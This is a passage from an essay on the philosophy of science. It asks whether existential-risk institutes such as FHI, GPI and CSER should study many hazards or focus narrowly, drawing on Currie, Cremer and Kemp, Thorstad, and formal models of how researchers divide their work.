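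### Why Currie thinks existential risk needs hot search

Currie argues that modern science encourages cold search. He draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who traced how this came about. When science became a profession in the nineteenth century, researchers came to depend on the approval of their peers. After the Second World War, governments began to fund particular projects that other scientists had reviewed, and reviewers prefer proposals with predictable results. Large laboratories made researchers more cautious still, because a leader who pursues a strange idea also puts the careers of junior colleagues at risk.

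Competition for posts strengthens these pressures. Currie cites a report that only three or four in every hundred doctoral students in the United Kingdom will get a permanent university post, which gives them good reason to choose safe subjects. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) presents evidence that innovative research does not, on average, earn enough extra citations to justify its risk. It suggests making job security independent of productivity early in a career, as Bell Labs did. FHI followed only half of this advice, relieving its researchers of much of the pressure to publish but giving them short contracts.

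Currie allows that cold search may be best for most of science. He judges incentives by whether they suit a subject's "epistemic situation", meaning the obstacles to knowledge in that subject and the resources for overcoming them. He calls a scientific community well-adapted when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given that situation. Scientists may respond very well to their incentives and still belong to a badly adapted community, if those incentives lead them away from what the community needs to know.

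He then describes the difficulties facing people who study existential risk. Many of the events are unprecedented. Geologists can use craters to estimate how often asteroids strike, but no engineered pandemic has ever wiped out a species like ours. The systems involved are also complex and hard to isolate. An extreme solar flare would disable satellites and temporarily strip away the ozone layer, and the final damage would depend on how trade, transport, health care and politics failed together. Because most of the events are improbable, researchers will often be unable to tell whether they were right. The public may overreact to their warnings, or stop listening after several disasters fail to occur. Nobody has a complete list of the possible sources of risk, or knows which questions about them will prove fruitful.

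Currie concludes that research on existential risk should be multidisciplinary, pluralistic and "opportunistic", a word Bostrom also used in 2006. Currie's models are palaeontology and geology, where evidence is also scarce. Researchers in these fields speculate freely about the past, because doing so often gives them something to test, and they borrow any method that helps.

Two of the features Currie lists, complexity and improbability, make every kind of research harder and could just as easily be reasons for moving slowly. His case for searching widely rests mainly on ignorance about which risks and questions matter. When researchers have no idea where the good answers are, questions close to existing work are no more promising than questions far from it, and Currie points out that wide-ranging searches may then be no riskier than cautious ones. But this reason weakens as researchers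 learn more. It supports searching widely at the start, but not after an institute has spent fifteen years finding out which questions are rewarding.

Currie also admits that his account does not clearly distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one, and that he cannot yet say which incentives should change.

### A physicist's case for conservatism

In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020), the philosopher Mike Schneider argued that remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli cast doubt on how well Currie's account applies. He concluded that philosophers do not yet understand how creativity and conservatism relate to the health of a science.

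In *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics*, Rovelli (2018) complained that theoretical physicists had adopted a "why not?" ideology, in which any idea deserves study so long as nobody has refuted it. He thought this had produced "mountains of useless theoretical work", and that arbitrary jumps have never been an effective way to do science. He argued that there are too many possibilities for anyone to find a good one by chance, and that people are less imaginative than they suppose, so what feels like wild speculation is mostly a rearrangement of old ideas.

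According to Rovelli, radical ideas that worked came from one of two sources. New data forced some on reluctant scientists. Kepler, for example, was using an ellipse only to approximate the motion of Mars, and was astonished when it worked better than his model. Others came from contradictions and unexplained coincidences in theories that were already successful. Einstein reached relativity by taking seriously Galileo's principle that velocity is relative, which others were too ready to give up. Rovelli calls this Einstein's "conservatism".

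These examples show a gap in Currie's account. Kepler's ellipse counts as creative by Currie's measure because it was a distant solution for astronomers who expected circles, but Kepler reached it by careful steps from an existing model. One of Currie's own examples is similar. Palaeontologists had divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups for over a century when Baron and colleagues proposed a different family tree in 2017. Currie describes the debate that followed as a science warming up, but it began with patient work on existing evidence, a fresh analysis of many anatomical features. If cold work can lead to distant conclusions, a funder who rewards distance for its own sake may get many leaps that produce few discoveries.

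Rovelli's advice is harder to follow outside physics, however. Physicists have successful theories whose contradictions they can study, and experiments that can force them to change their minds. Researchers on existential risk have no comparable theory of how civilisations end, and they cannot wait for a catastrophe to test their ideas. Yet Rovelli's warning about the number of possibilities applies even more strongly to them. When astronomers detected gravitational waves and light from the same collision of two neutron stars, they ruled out many rival theories of gravity at once. Nobody can rule out imagined catastrophes in this way, so a field that rewarded wild scenarios could accumulate hundreds of them with no way to discard any.

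Some of FHI's better work on risk followed Rovelli's pattern more closely than Currie's. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined existing assessments of whether particle accelerators could destroy the planet. They pointed out that when experts calculate a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake may be larger than the probability itself. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one report in a thousand has a serious flaw. Readers cannot simply adopt the one-in-a-billion figure, because most of the risk may lie in the cases where the report is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg found this general problem of method by examining a weakness in established work, without inventing a new hazard.

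Much of the case for searching widely still holds, because Rovelli is criticising arbitrary answers, while a founder is choosing among questions. An institute can ask a volcanologist about super-eruptions, an epidemiologist about pandemics and a lawyer about weapons treaties. Each can use the ordinary methods of their discipline, so the institute can cover many hazards without anyone making a speculative leap. Rovelli's criticism does undermine the stronger idea that researchers on existential risk should get credit for proposing solutions far from what their colleagues expect. FHI's third test for a question, that somebody should have an idea of how to answer it, is a sensible guard against this.

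### Searches that nobody remembers

Even a disciplined wide search may not add to what a group knows. Currie concedes that this may happen when people make large leaps and lose information about earlier searches. This is the main objection to breadth from advocates of focus, and it needs a more exact answer than Currie gives.

Suppose a field has 100 candidate questions, and five researchers each examine one question a year. If they keep good records and never repeat a question, they will have examined 50 after ten years. If they keep no records and pick at random, they will have examined about 40 different questions on average. Duplicated effort reduces their coverage by only a fifth. The missing records do more harm, because nobody knows which 40 questions were examined or which were worth pursuing, so the next researcher has to start again. Recording what a group found therefore matters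 more than planning efficiently who examines which question.

FHI kept some of its results in forms that others could use. A workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a human mind into a computer, led to a published roadmap in 2008, and many of the participants met again in 2023, along with newcomers, to assess progress. FHI's later papers on observation selection effects also drew on its earlier ones. Handing a topic to a specialised group is another way to preserve what a search has found, since the group can keep building on it after the original researchers have left.

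Failed searches are harder to preserve. Currie notes that journals often have rules against publishing negative results, so a researcher who spends a year on a question and finds nothing may leave no record of it. FHI's contracts made this worse, because if about 70% of those it hired received no offer to stay on, they must have taken a good deal of knowledge about dead ends with them, unless they wrote it down. GPI's agendas helped in part by listing the subjects it had postponed. An institute that plans to search widely needs a similar list of what it has tried, who tried it and why they stopped, so that a later researcher with a better method knows which questions to reopen.

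## The case for keeping several foundations from the start

A group can search widely and still judge everything it finds by one standard. FHI looked into dozens of topics, but a researcher who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk will ask of each one whether it could end intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential. Pluralists want a field to use several standards from the start, because people who join later tend to adopt the definitions they find there.

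*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a detailed version of this case. Cremer and Kemp were criticising their own field. When they released the first version of the paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp use the name "techno-utopian approach" for a combination of three beliefs that they think has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human one, perhaps as enhanced people or as minds running on computers. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, regardless of who has it or when. Strong longtermism is the view about the far future that GPI's founders defended.

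Anyone who holds all three has a reason to put existential risk above almost everything else. Bostrom has suggested that our descendants could run a hundred trillion trillion trillion conscious minds per century in our part of the universe alone. If those lives would be good and count as much as present ones, losing them would be far worse than any ordinary disaster.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people hold this combination of views. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey shows what the world's population thinks, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They worry that the field has relied on one unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

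They describe the approach as an "ideal type", so an author can share its broad outlook without accepting every part. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the charge hard to refute. Showing that a well-known author rejects transhumanism, for example, would not show that the approach lacks influence.

### How definitions and tools can hide values

In 2013 Bostrom classified existential risks by whether they would stop civilisation from reaching and keeping "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

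Newer definitions do not mention technology. Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and another definition describes it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. But someone still has to decide what counts as potential or value. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time to reflect on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know which risks to remove first unless they already have some idea of which futures are worth protecting. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about equality or freedom might disagree. Cremer and Kemp even find an advantage in Bostrom's wording, because readers can see his values and reject them.

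They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, including extinction. The dispute is therefore mostly about losses short of extinction, and about how much to sacrifice to prevent those losses or extinction itself.

Expected value calculations can hide value judgements in a similar way. Bostrom argued in 2013 that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. His argument depends on counting people who might one day exist. A reader who thinks nobody is harmed by never being born could accept all of his probabilities and still reach a very different answer.

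Cremer and Kemp also find a hidden factual assumption in many of the field's best-known texts, that dangerous technology is more or less inevitable. They say these texts therefore recommend developing protective technologies first and seldom consider bans. Ord, for example, thinks AI is the largest source of existential risk this century, but he recommends research on making it safe instead of a halt. As evidence that governments can stop a technology, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed military research on changing the weather. One treaty is weak evidence about technologies that promise far larger military or commercial rewards, but an institute that assumes bans are hopeless will not hire people who could study whether they work.

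### One pair of hazards, two rankings

An invented example shows how a definition can determine an institute's priorities. Suppose that over the next century an engineered pathogen has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise does no harm. A global harvest failure has a one-in-ten chance of killing 800 million people and a separate one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone.

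| Measure (all numbers invented) | Pathogen | Harvest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 8 million | about 80 million |
| Chance of losing at least 25% of the population | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of losing at least 10% of the population | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

The pathogen is 100 times as important as the harvest failure when measured by the chance of extinction, but a tenth as important when measured by expected deaths.

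The 25% and 10% thresholds come from *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change. Its definitions were meant not to depend on anyone's view of humanity's potential. It defined global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. It used the term "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10% or more. The paper called these thresholds partly arbitrary, and in the example, moving from one to the other reverses the ranking.

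If future people were counted, the pathogen would clearly take priority. Jason Matheny's low estimate is that ten thousand trillion more people could live if humanity stays on Earth. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing them all means an expected loss of ten trillion lives, so the difference between 8 million and 80 million present deaths hardly matters.

People who disagree about the ranking may agree on every fact in the table. But an institute that follows the first row will hire virologists, while one that follows the second will hire agronomists. After five years, each will know much more about its own hazard and have staff with a stake in continuing to study it, so it can keep its early definition even after the arguments for it no longer hold.

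Citation figures give the idea some support. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations by May 2021 for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together, against 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed another way of analysing existential risk. Adjusting for age and number of papers narrows the gap to about 39 citations per paper per year for Bostrom's papers and about 8 for the newer one. The remaining gap may be partly because Bostrom's papers came first, but they may also be more useful. Definitions also sometimes change. GPI corrected its own definition of longtermism within two years, although it went on studying longtermism.

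### Separating risk from ethics

Cremer and Kemp recommend dividing the field's work into four inquiries. Two are mainly ethical: whether human extinction would be bad and why, and which forms of society are worth having or avoiding. The other two are mainly scientific: what could cause a global catastrophe, and what could cause extinction. They also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow better methods of risk assessment from other fields, recruit people with more varied beliefs and submit policy proposals to democratic judgement.

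The separation would help people use one another's results. If the researchers in the example published the whole table, readers with different values could each consult the row they cared about. This answers part of the worry that pluralism prevents cumulative research, since people can build on an estimate without sharing its author's ethics.

It does less to help a founder decide what to study. The founder has to choose between the pathogen and the harvests before there are any results to publish, and that choice depends on values. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. But when choosing its first projects, an institute could rank hazards under two or three value assumptions and give priority to any that rank high under all of them.

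Defenders of the older approach can answer that it needs far weaker premises than Cremer and Kemp suggest. People who believe that the future could contain much more value than the present, and that we ought to protect it, have a strong reason to work on existential risk even if they are not transhumanists or total utilitarians. Ord also appeals to duties between generations and to virtues that a whole civilisation might have. If many moral views lead to the same work, founders lose little by starting from one of them.

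Cremer and Kemp reply that such arguments show why many theories condemn extinction, but not why all those theories would support strong longtermism. The reply succeeds against anyone who claims that existential risk should come before nearly everything else. It is weaker against an institute that studies only how extinction might happen, because people can agree to study that while disagreeing about how much it matters.

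Cremer and Kemp's proposal to democratise the field raises a different difficulty. They would have assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate and decide on policy recommendations. They note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended extensive reforms, and they expect voters to reject policies that would sacrifice living people for a small gain in the chance of a distant utopia. But such an assembly includes only people alive today, so it is not a neutral judge of how much future generations should count.

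They also argue that democracy would improve the research itself, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers did better than a less diverse group whose members were individually more able. In Hong and Page's model, everyone can tell whether a new solution improves on the old one. Researchers on existential risk often can't tell, so a more varied group might produce more ideas without getting better at choosing among them.

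### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

One of the methods Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to adopt is the scheme from disaster research that splits a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, applied the first three components to existential risk. They wrote the risk as a product:

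Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The formula cannot yield a number, because nobody has units for vulnerability, but it does imply that reducing any one of the three factors reduces the risk. An institute that studies only hazards will miss the other two ways of reducing it.

Liu and his co-authors called slow collapses in which no single event looks spectacular "boring apocalypses". They classified vulnerabilities partly by how people come to have them. Some result from omission, such as failing to build a defence against asteroids, and others from negligence, such as relying on a few staple crops. People also create or keep some on purpose. For example, a country that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a greater chance of accidental war because it thinks this will deter its enemies. Changing such a policy is work for lawyers and political scientists.

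Kemp and colleagues also included the fourth component, response. For example, some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a solar flare then stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly. Cremer and Kemp see the same problem in political responses. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones, as a protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. A government could use such a system to entrench itself permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

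People's responses to a disaster can also overturn the ranking in the invented example. Suppose that after one in fifty of the great harvest failures, governments ban food exports, fight over what is left and start a nuclear war that eventually kills everyone. The chance of extinction from a harvest failure then rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 500, twice the figure for the pathogen. A researcher who cares only about extinction would therefore have been wrong to ignore harvest failures. This argument for broader methods does not depend on any disagreement about values.

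The method brings in many disciplines. The agenda in *Climate Endgame* needs climate scientists to study extreme states of the Earth, and specialists in health and agriculture to trace how warming could cause mass deaths. It also needs archaeologists and historians to examine how earlier societies coped with changes in climate, and economists and political scientists to study how shocks spread through modern ones. The paper had eleven authors, including an anthropologist, a public health researcher and several Earth scientists. *Climate Endgame* suggests combining the results through maps of cause and effect, structured interviews with experts, and existing computer models of financial crises.

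Disaster agencies use similar terms. *What could go wrong?*, an essay on lists of possible crises, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster office that looked for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with particular vulnerabilities and exposures. A pluralist institute can therefore borrow a shared vocabulary from an established field and does not need to focus on a single question to develop one.

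The method has drawbacks that matter most to a small institute. Liu and his co-authors admit that the added complexity makes responses harder to frame, and that trying to fix one weakness may create another. Their lists of vulnerabilities and exposures include urbanisation, high fertility, computer chips and distrust of government. If nearly every social problem can contribute to existential risk, a director with six posts can't use the method to decide which problems to leave out.

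It also adds little for some hazards. Liu and his co-authors concede that nobody could reduce their vulnerability to a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence is one of these hazards. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to defeat any defence will want to work on the hazard itself. Liu and his co-authors agree that this work is needed, but point out that weaker systems could still help a dictatorship repress its people, or upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where weapons are hidden.

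Specialists may also dispute how pluralists describe the fields they draw on. Kemp and colleagues argued that climate scientists had neglected warming of 3°C or more. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such outcomes deserve study, but replied that they already had priority in scientific and public debate and that official climate reports overemphasised catastrophic scenarios. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintained that these risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study. An institute that covers many fields needs people who can judge such disputes in each one.

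### Breadth at Cambridge

CSER says it based its main research project on the hypothesis that studying extreme risks together in one interdisciplinary centre, with close links to technologists and policymakers, would produce new insights and approaches. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project.

The project's list of related resources includes work on preventing supervolcanic eruptions, preserving the ban on chemical weapons and representing future generations in British policymaking. Other entries examine how languages hinder science, how Korean cities cope with climate change and how to combine experts' judgements. The list also includes Liu and his co-authors' paper, which they presented at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk in 2016. Researchers outside CSER wrote some of the entries, so the list reflects CSER's network as well as the work of its own staff.

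CSER describes a full-time team of fourteen working on biological risks, environmental risks, artificial intelligence and managing extreme technological risk in general. Divided evenly, the team would have three or four people on each subject. That might be just enough for colleagues to check one another's work, but it would leave little room for a fifth subject.

To test the hypothesis, someone would have to look beyond the spread of subjects, identify results that depended on having the disciplines together, and compare them with what separate groups had achieved. Work on methods is the most promising place to look for such results. A technique for combining experts' estimates can serve a volcanologist and a virologist equally well, so researchers who study different hazards can build on each other's results.

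CSER's breadth in disciplines and hazards also does not guarantee breadth in values. Beyond the harm to people now alive, its project page justifies the work mainly on the grounds that a collapse could remove the chance of a good future and that it seems discriminatory to disregard people not yet born. This position is much weaker than strong longtermism, and many moral views would support it. But a group of ecologists, lawyers and philosophers can all accept it, so a founder who wants several value assumptions has to look for them separately.

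### Dissent at the Global Priorities Institute

The best evidence that an early focus doesn't shut out dissent is that GPI published David Thorstad's papers, which threatened its main subject. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argued against the idea that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it enormously valuable.

His simplest model supposes that every century has the same value and carries the same risk. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive 4 more full centuries. Removing all the risk from this century alone would raise the figure to 5. At a risk of 1%, the same change would raise it from 99 to 100. High risk does not make the work more valuable, because the gain in both cases is one century, which may contain a great deal of good but not an astronomical amount.

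The gain becomes much larger if this century is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is 20% now but will fall to one in 10,000 per century and stay there. Removing this century's risk would then add 2,000 expected centuries. Advocates who claim that present risk is high and that reducing it would bring astronomical benefits therefore need a reason to expect such a fall. Thorstad examined several possible reasons, including the hope that people will settle other planets or grow wiser, and did not find them convincing.

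*Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) identifies three errors in published estimates of the value of reducing risk, including Bostrom's. The first is treating a small change in humanity's total risk as a small achievement. For even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, humanity would need to keep its average risk to about two in a million per century. The second is ignoring that people who survive one catastrophe may die in another. The third is assuming that the population will grow to the largest size its environment allows, although birth rates may keep it far smaller. Correcting these errors lowers the estimates by many orders of magnitude.

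These papers show that GPI let its researchers attack a conclusion that much of its programme depended on. They also show an advantage of criticism from within, since Thorstad's opponents could not dismiss him for having different values when he used their own method, expected value.

For the same reason, the papers answer only part of the pluralists' objection. Cremer and Kemp doubt whether anyone can do these calculations reliably, and object to the values that go into them. Thorstad shows that the results may be much lower, but leaves open whether these are the right calculations to do. A reader who thinks that possible people have no claim to exist would find both Bostrom's figures and Thorstad's corrections irrelevant.

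GPI did publish some work that did not assume total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp cite a paper in its series by Stefan Riedener on existential risk from the perspective of Thomist Christianity, and another by Tarsney and Thomas on theories that do not simply add up the value of each life. But GPI hired philosophers and economists, who were unlikely to object, as a disaster researcher might, that the field was analysing risk in the wrong way.

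A publication list also omits criticisms that people kept to themselves because they feared losing funding or friends. Thorstad's papers show that a focused institute can tolerate radical disagreement about its conclusions. To get equally radical disagreement about its definitions and methods, it would probably have to appoint some people who reject them.

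## The case for narrow institutes within a broad field

According to the fourth position, no single institute needs to cover every hazard, discipline and set of values, because other institutes can cover what it leaves out. People who reject one institute's definitions and methods can work at another. GPI could study longtermism with philosophers and economists while virologists elsewhere studied pandemics, and the field would be broad even though each group was narrow. GPI relied on the same idea when its agendas called global priorities research an umbrella.

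Having narrow institutes within a broad field works only if the field achieves more by dividing its researchers than by concentrating them, and if the institutes leave out different things. Philosophers of science have modelled mathematically what a community gains by dividing its researchers. Whether real institutes leave out different things depends largely on who founds and funds them.

### Ten researchers and two lines of work

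In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who all want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. They never find the structure, because only the toy models would have revealed it. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better if a few had used the less promising method.

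The argument works because each extra researcher on a method usually adds less than the one before. As an illustration, suppose ten researchers can work on two independent lines, A and B, and n is the number of people on a line.

Chance that A succeeds = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

Chance that B succeeds = 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

With equal numbers of people, A is always twice as likely to succeed as B. The first person on A gives it a 0.18 chance of success, but the tenth raises that chance only from 0.576 to 0.583. The tenth person would do more good as the first researcher on B, raising its chance from 0 to 0.09.

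If all ten work on A, the chance of success is 0.583. If seven work on A and three on B, A's chance falls to 0.551 and B's rises to 0.197. The chance that both fail is then 0.449 × 0.803, or 0.361, so the chance of at least one success is 0.639.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.614 | 0.666 |
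| 8 | 2 | 0.632 | 0.718 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.639 | 0.748 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.637 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.624 | 0.749 |

Kitcher's chemists need only one method to work, since a second solution to the same problem adds little. But a defence against pandemics does nothing to prevent a nuclear war, so when researchers work on separate hazards, a second success may be worth as much as the first. The average number of successes is then a better measure than the chance of at least one. Dividing the researchers raises the average by up to 30%, but raises the chance of at least one success by only about 10%. The case for dividing a field is therefore stronger when its lines of research address separate hazards than when they are rival ways of dealing with the same one.

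The case for dividing researchers is weaker when the field is very small. With four researchers, the same formulas give a 0.456 probability of at least one success if everyone works on A, and 0.449 if one person moves to B. With five, moving one person raises the probability slightly, from 0.499 to 0.505. On these invented numbers, a field as small as existential risk research was in 2006 might have done best to concentrate, while a larger field should divide.

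Kitcher gave a general rule. In his version, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most that any number of workers could achieve and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra effort. To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that the two methods could not both succeed. If p₁ belongs to the better method, p₂ to the worse one, and N is the total number of workers, the community should divide whenever

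ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Dividing researchers among hazards makes more sense when the workforce is large, when adding people to a method quickly raises its chance of success, and when the options differ little in promise. A director who thinks one hazard is a hundred times as tractable as another has much less reason to assign anyone to the second.

### When a line needs six people

Advocates of focus will object that the first person on a new line often achieves nothing. Suppose that, in the example, a line produces no results until at least six people are working on it. Putting all ten researchers on A is then best. Putting six on A and four on B gives a 0.529 chance of success, because the four on B produce nothing, and putting five on each gives no chance.

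Kitcher also considered a version of this problem in which returns grow slowly at first, speed up once researchers reach a critical mass, and then level off. If less than half the workforce is enough to get the full return from either method, the community should pursue both. If a method could absorb the entire workforce and still benefit from more people, everybody should work on the better one. Between these cases, the answer depends on how much more promising one method is than the other.

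Adding two researchers changes the result of the example. With twelve people, six can work on each line, and the chance of at least one success is 0.654, against 0.592 if all twelve work on A. Suppose the six people on each line have to work together in one place, as GPI's founders thought economists had to. Then both lines are viable if one institute of six takes A and another takes B, but neither line will produce anything if each institute puts three people on A and three on B. So the arguments about critical mass that led GPI to specialise also support a field of specialised institutes, once the field has enough people for more than one.

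### Prizes and loyal minorities

Kitcher argued that vanity and ambition could help a community reach the optimal division of researchers. Suppose that each line in the example carries a prize, that everyone on a successful line has the same chance of winning it, and that researchers choose their line only to improve their own chances. With all ten researchers on A, each has about a 5.8% chance of winning, while someone who leaves to work on B alone has a 9% chance. A second person also gains by leaving, but a third would lose, so the group settles with eight on A and two on B. Its chance of at least one success is then 0.632, close to the best possible figure of 0.639.

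Loyalty can have the same effect. Kitcher thought that geologists were better off because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. He also described researchers who take on a theory they think inferior because they want the whole community to succeed and see that enough others are already working on the better one.

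Ambition works less well when a line of research needs a critical mass, because one person who leaves a crowded line for it achieves nothing alone. Kitcher suggested that laboratories could solve this, since a director who changes subject takes the staff along. In the example with twelve researchers, though, even a laboratory of six would have reason to stay on A with everyone else. Moving to B would lower each member's chance of a prize from 4.9% to 4.4%, although it would raise the community's chance of a success from 59.2% to 65.4%. A funder, or someone else who cares about the community's chance, would have to compensate the laboratory's members for moving.

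Kitcher also assumed that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it. He defended this as an idealisation of the familiar sense that a method is overcrowded or needs more people to stand a chance. The assumption fits chemistry better than existential risk, because his chemists can tell at once whether a proposed structure is right. A group working to prevent an engineered pandemic may never find out whether it succeeded, so neither prizes nor a sense of overcrowding will guide researchers reliably.

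### Why shared results can end a search too early

Researchers who start on different lines of research may still all abandon the same one. Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to show how sharing results can cause this. In some conditions, a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's experiments, although it took longer to reach the right answer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. With Zollman's numbers, the old drug works for 50% of patients, which every doctor knows. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above one half. In every round, each doctor treats a batch of patients,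 then revises her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The simulation ends when everyone is almost certain that the new drug is better, or when everyone prescribes the old one.

A doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one. If the new drug is better but all the doctors return to the old one, they will get no further evidence to correct their mistake.

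Bad luck can easily cause this. Suppose a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients. She should expect 501 successes, but about 46% of the time she will see fewer than 500, which is evidence for the wrong conclusion. If several doctors have unlucky batches early on and everyone sees every result, they may all give up the new drug at once. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbours, an unlucky batch affects only three doctors. Others keep prescribing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the doubters to resume using it.

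Zollman compared ring networks with fully connected ones in groups of three to ten members, and also tested every possible network of six. Groups with more connections were faster but less likely to settle on the better option. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, he confirmed this in 2010 with a version in which researchers could hold a wider range of beliefs. He also found that stubbornness could replace isolation, since people with extreme opinions take longer to give them up. Groups did better when their members held different opinions for some time, which philosophers call transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other ways of improving group decisions, including inertia and errors in communication, work the same way.

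However, the diversity has to end eventually. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that the mechanisms that create it can do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. In Zollman's later model, groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected never agreed.

Rosenstock and colleagues compare the isolated members of Zollman's networks to pockets of researchers who hold different views for a while and eventually share the successful ones. A field of narrow institutes looks much like this. Researchers at one institute talk every day, while those at another learn of their results months later from a published paper. So each group has time to develop its own line of research before a discouraging result from elsewhere leads it to stop.

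But Rosenstock and colleagues also found that sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of evidence and very little difference between the options. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. They reran the model with success rates for the better option between 50.1% and 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and communities of 4 to 100 people, with at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. In the example, if the new drug worked for 55% of patients and the doctors wondered whether the figure was 55% or 45%, fewer than one in every thousand batches of 1,000 would mislead them, so they could safely share everything.

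Existential risk research seems to meet these conditions better than most sciences. It has little data and few researchers, who struggle to tell which of two approaches is better. But in the model, a steady supply of evidence eventually corrects doctors who persist with a worse drug. Nothing similar corrects an institute that studies unprecedented disasters, so isolated groups might go on disagreeing. The usual historical illustration of the model, the long neglect of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, is also in dispute, as *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) explains.

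The model therefore provides no good reason for institutes to hide their results from each other. It supports the weaker conclusion that a field should not let one negative finding end a line of research everywhere at once. An institute with its own staff and a few years of secure funding is well placed to continue the work after such a finding.

### Followers and mavericks

Zollman's doctors have only two options, and Kitcher's chemists already know how promising theirs are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models researchers who have many approaches to choose from and don't know which are good. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, compares this to exploring a landscape without yet knowing its shape.

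As Currie describes the model, each square on a grid represents one way of studying a topic, such as a particular kind of experiment, and its height represents the importance of what a researcher would find there. Researchers start on random squares and move only to neighbouring ones. "Followers" prefer squares that someone has already visited, and "mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has. A population of followers may all end up on a low hill and miss a mountain nearby. Mavericks explore more of the grid, but their approach probably takes more resources.

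Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks encouraged followers to achieve more, and concluded that a mixture of the two was ideal in many areas of research. On this view, a field could benefit from one institute like FHI, which opened up neglected subjects, and several narrower ones that followed up its findings.

Two papers published in 2015 cast doubt on that conclusion. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy. They also identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's case for dividing labour, and used a more general version of the model to argue that researchers on complicated landscapes may gain little by learning from each other. Johanna Thoma objected that Weisberg and Muldoon's model implies everyone should be a maverick, a result she attributed to implausible assumptions. She built a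 different landscape model in which a mixture of strategies did help, as long as researchers were flexible enough in choosing their topics.

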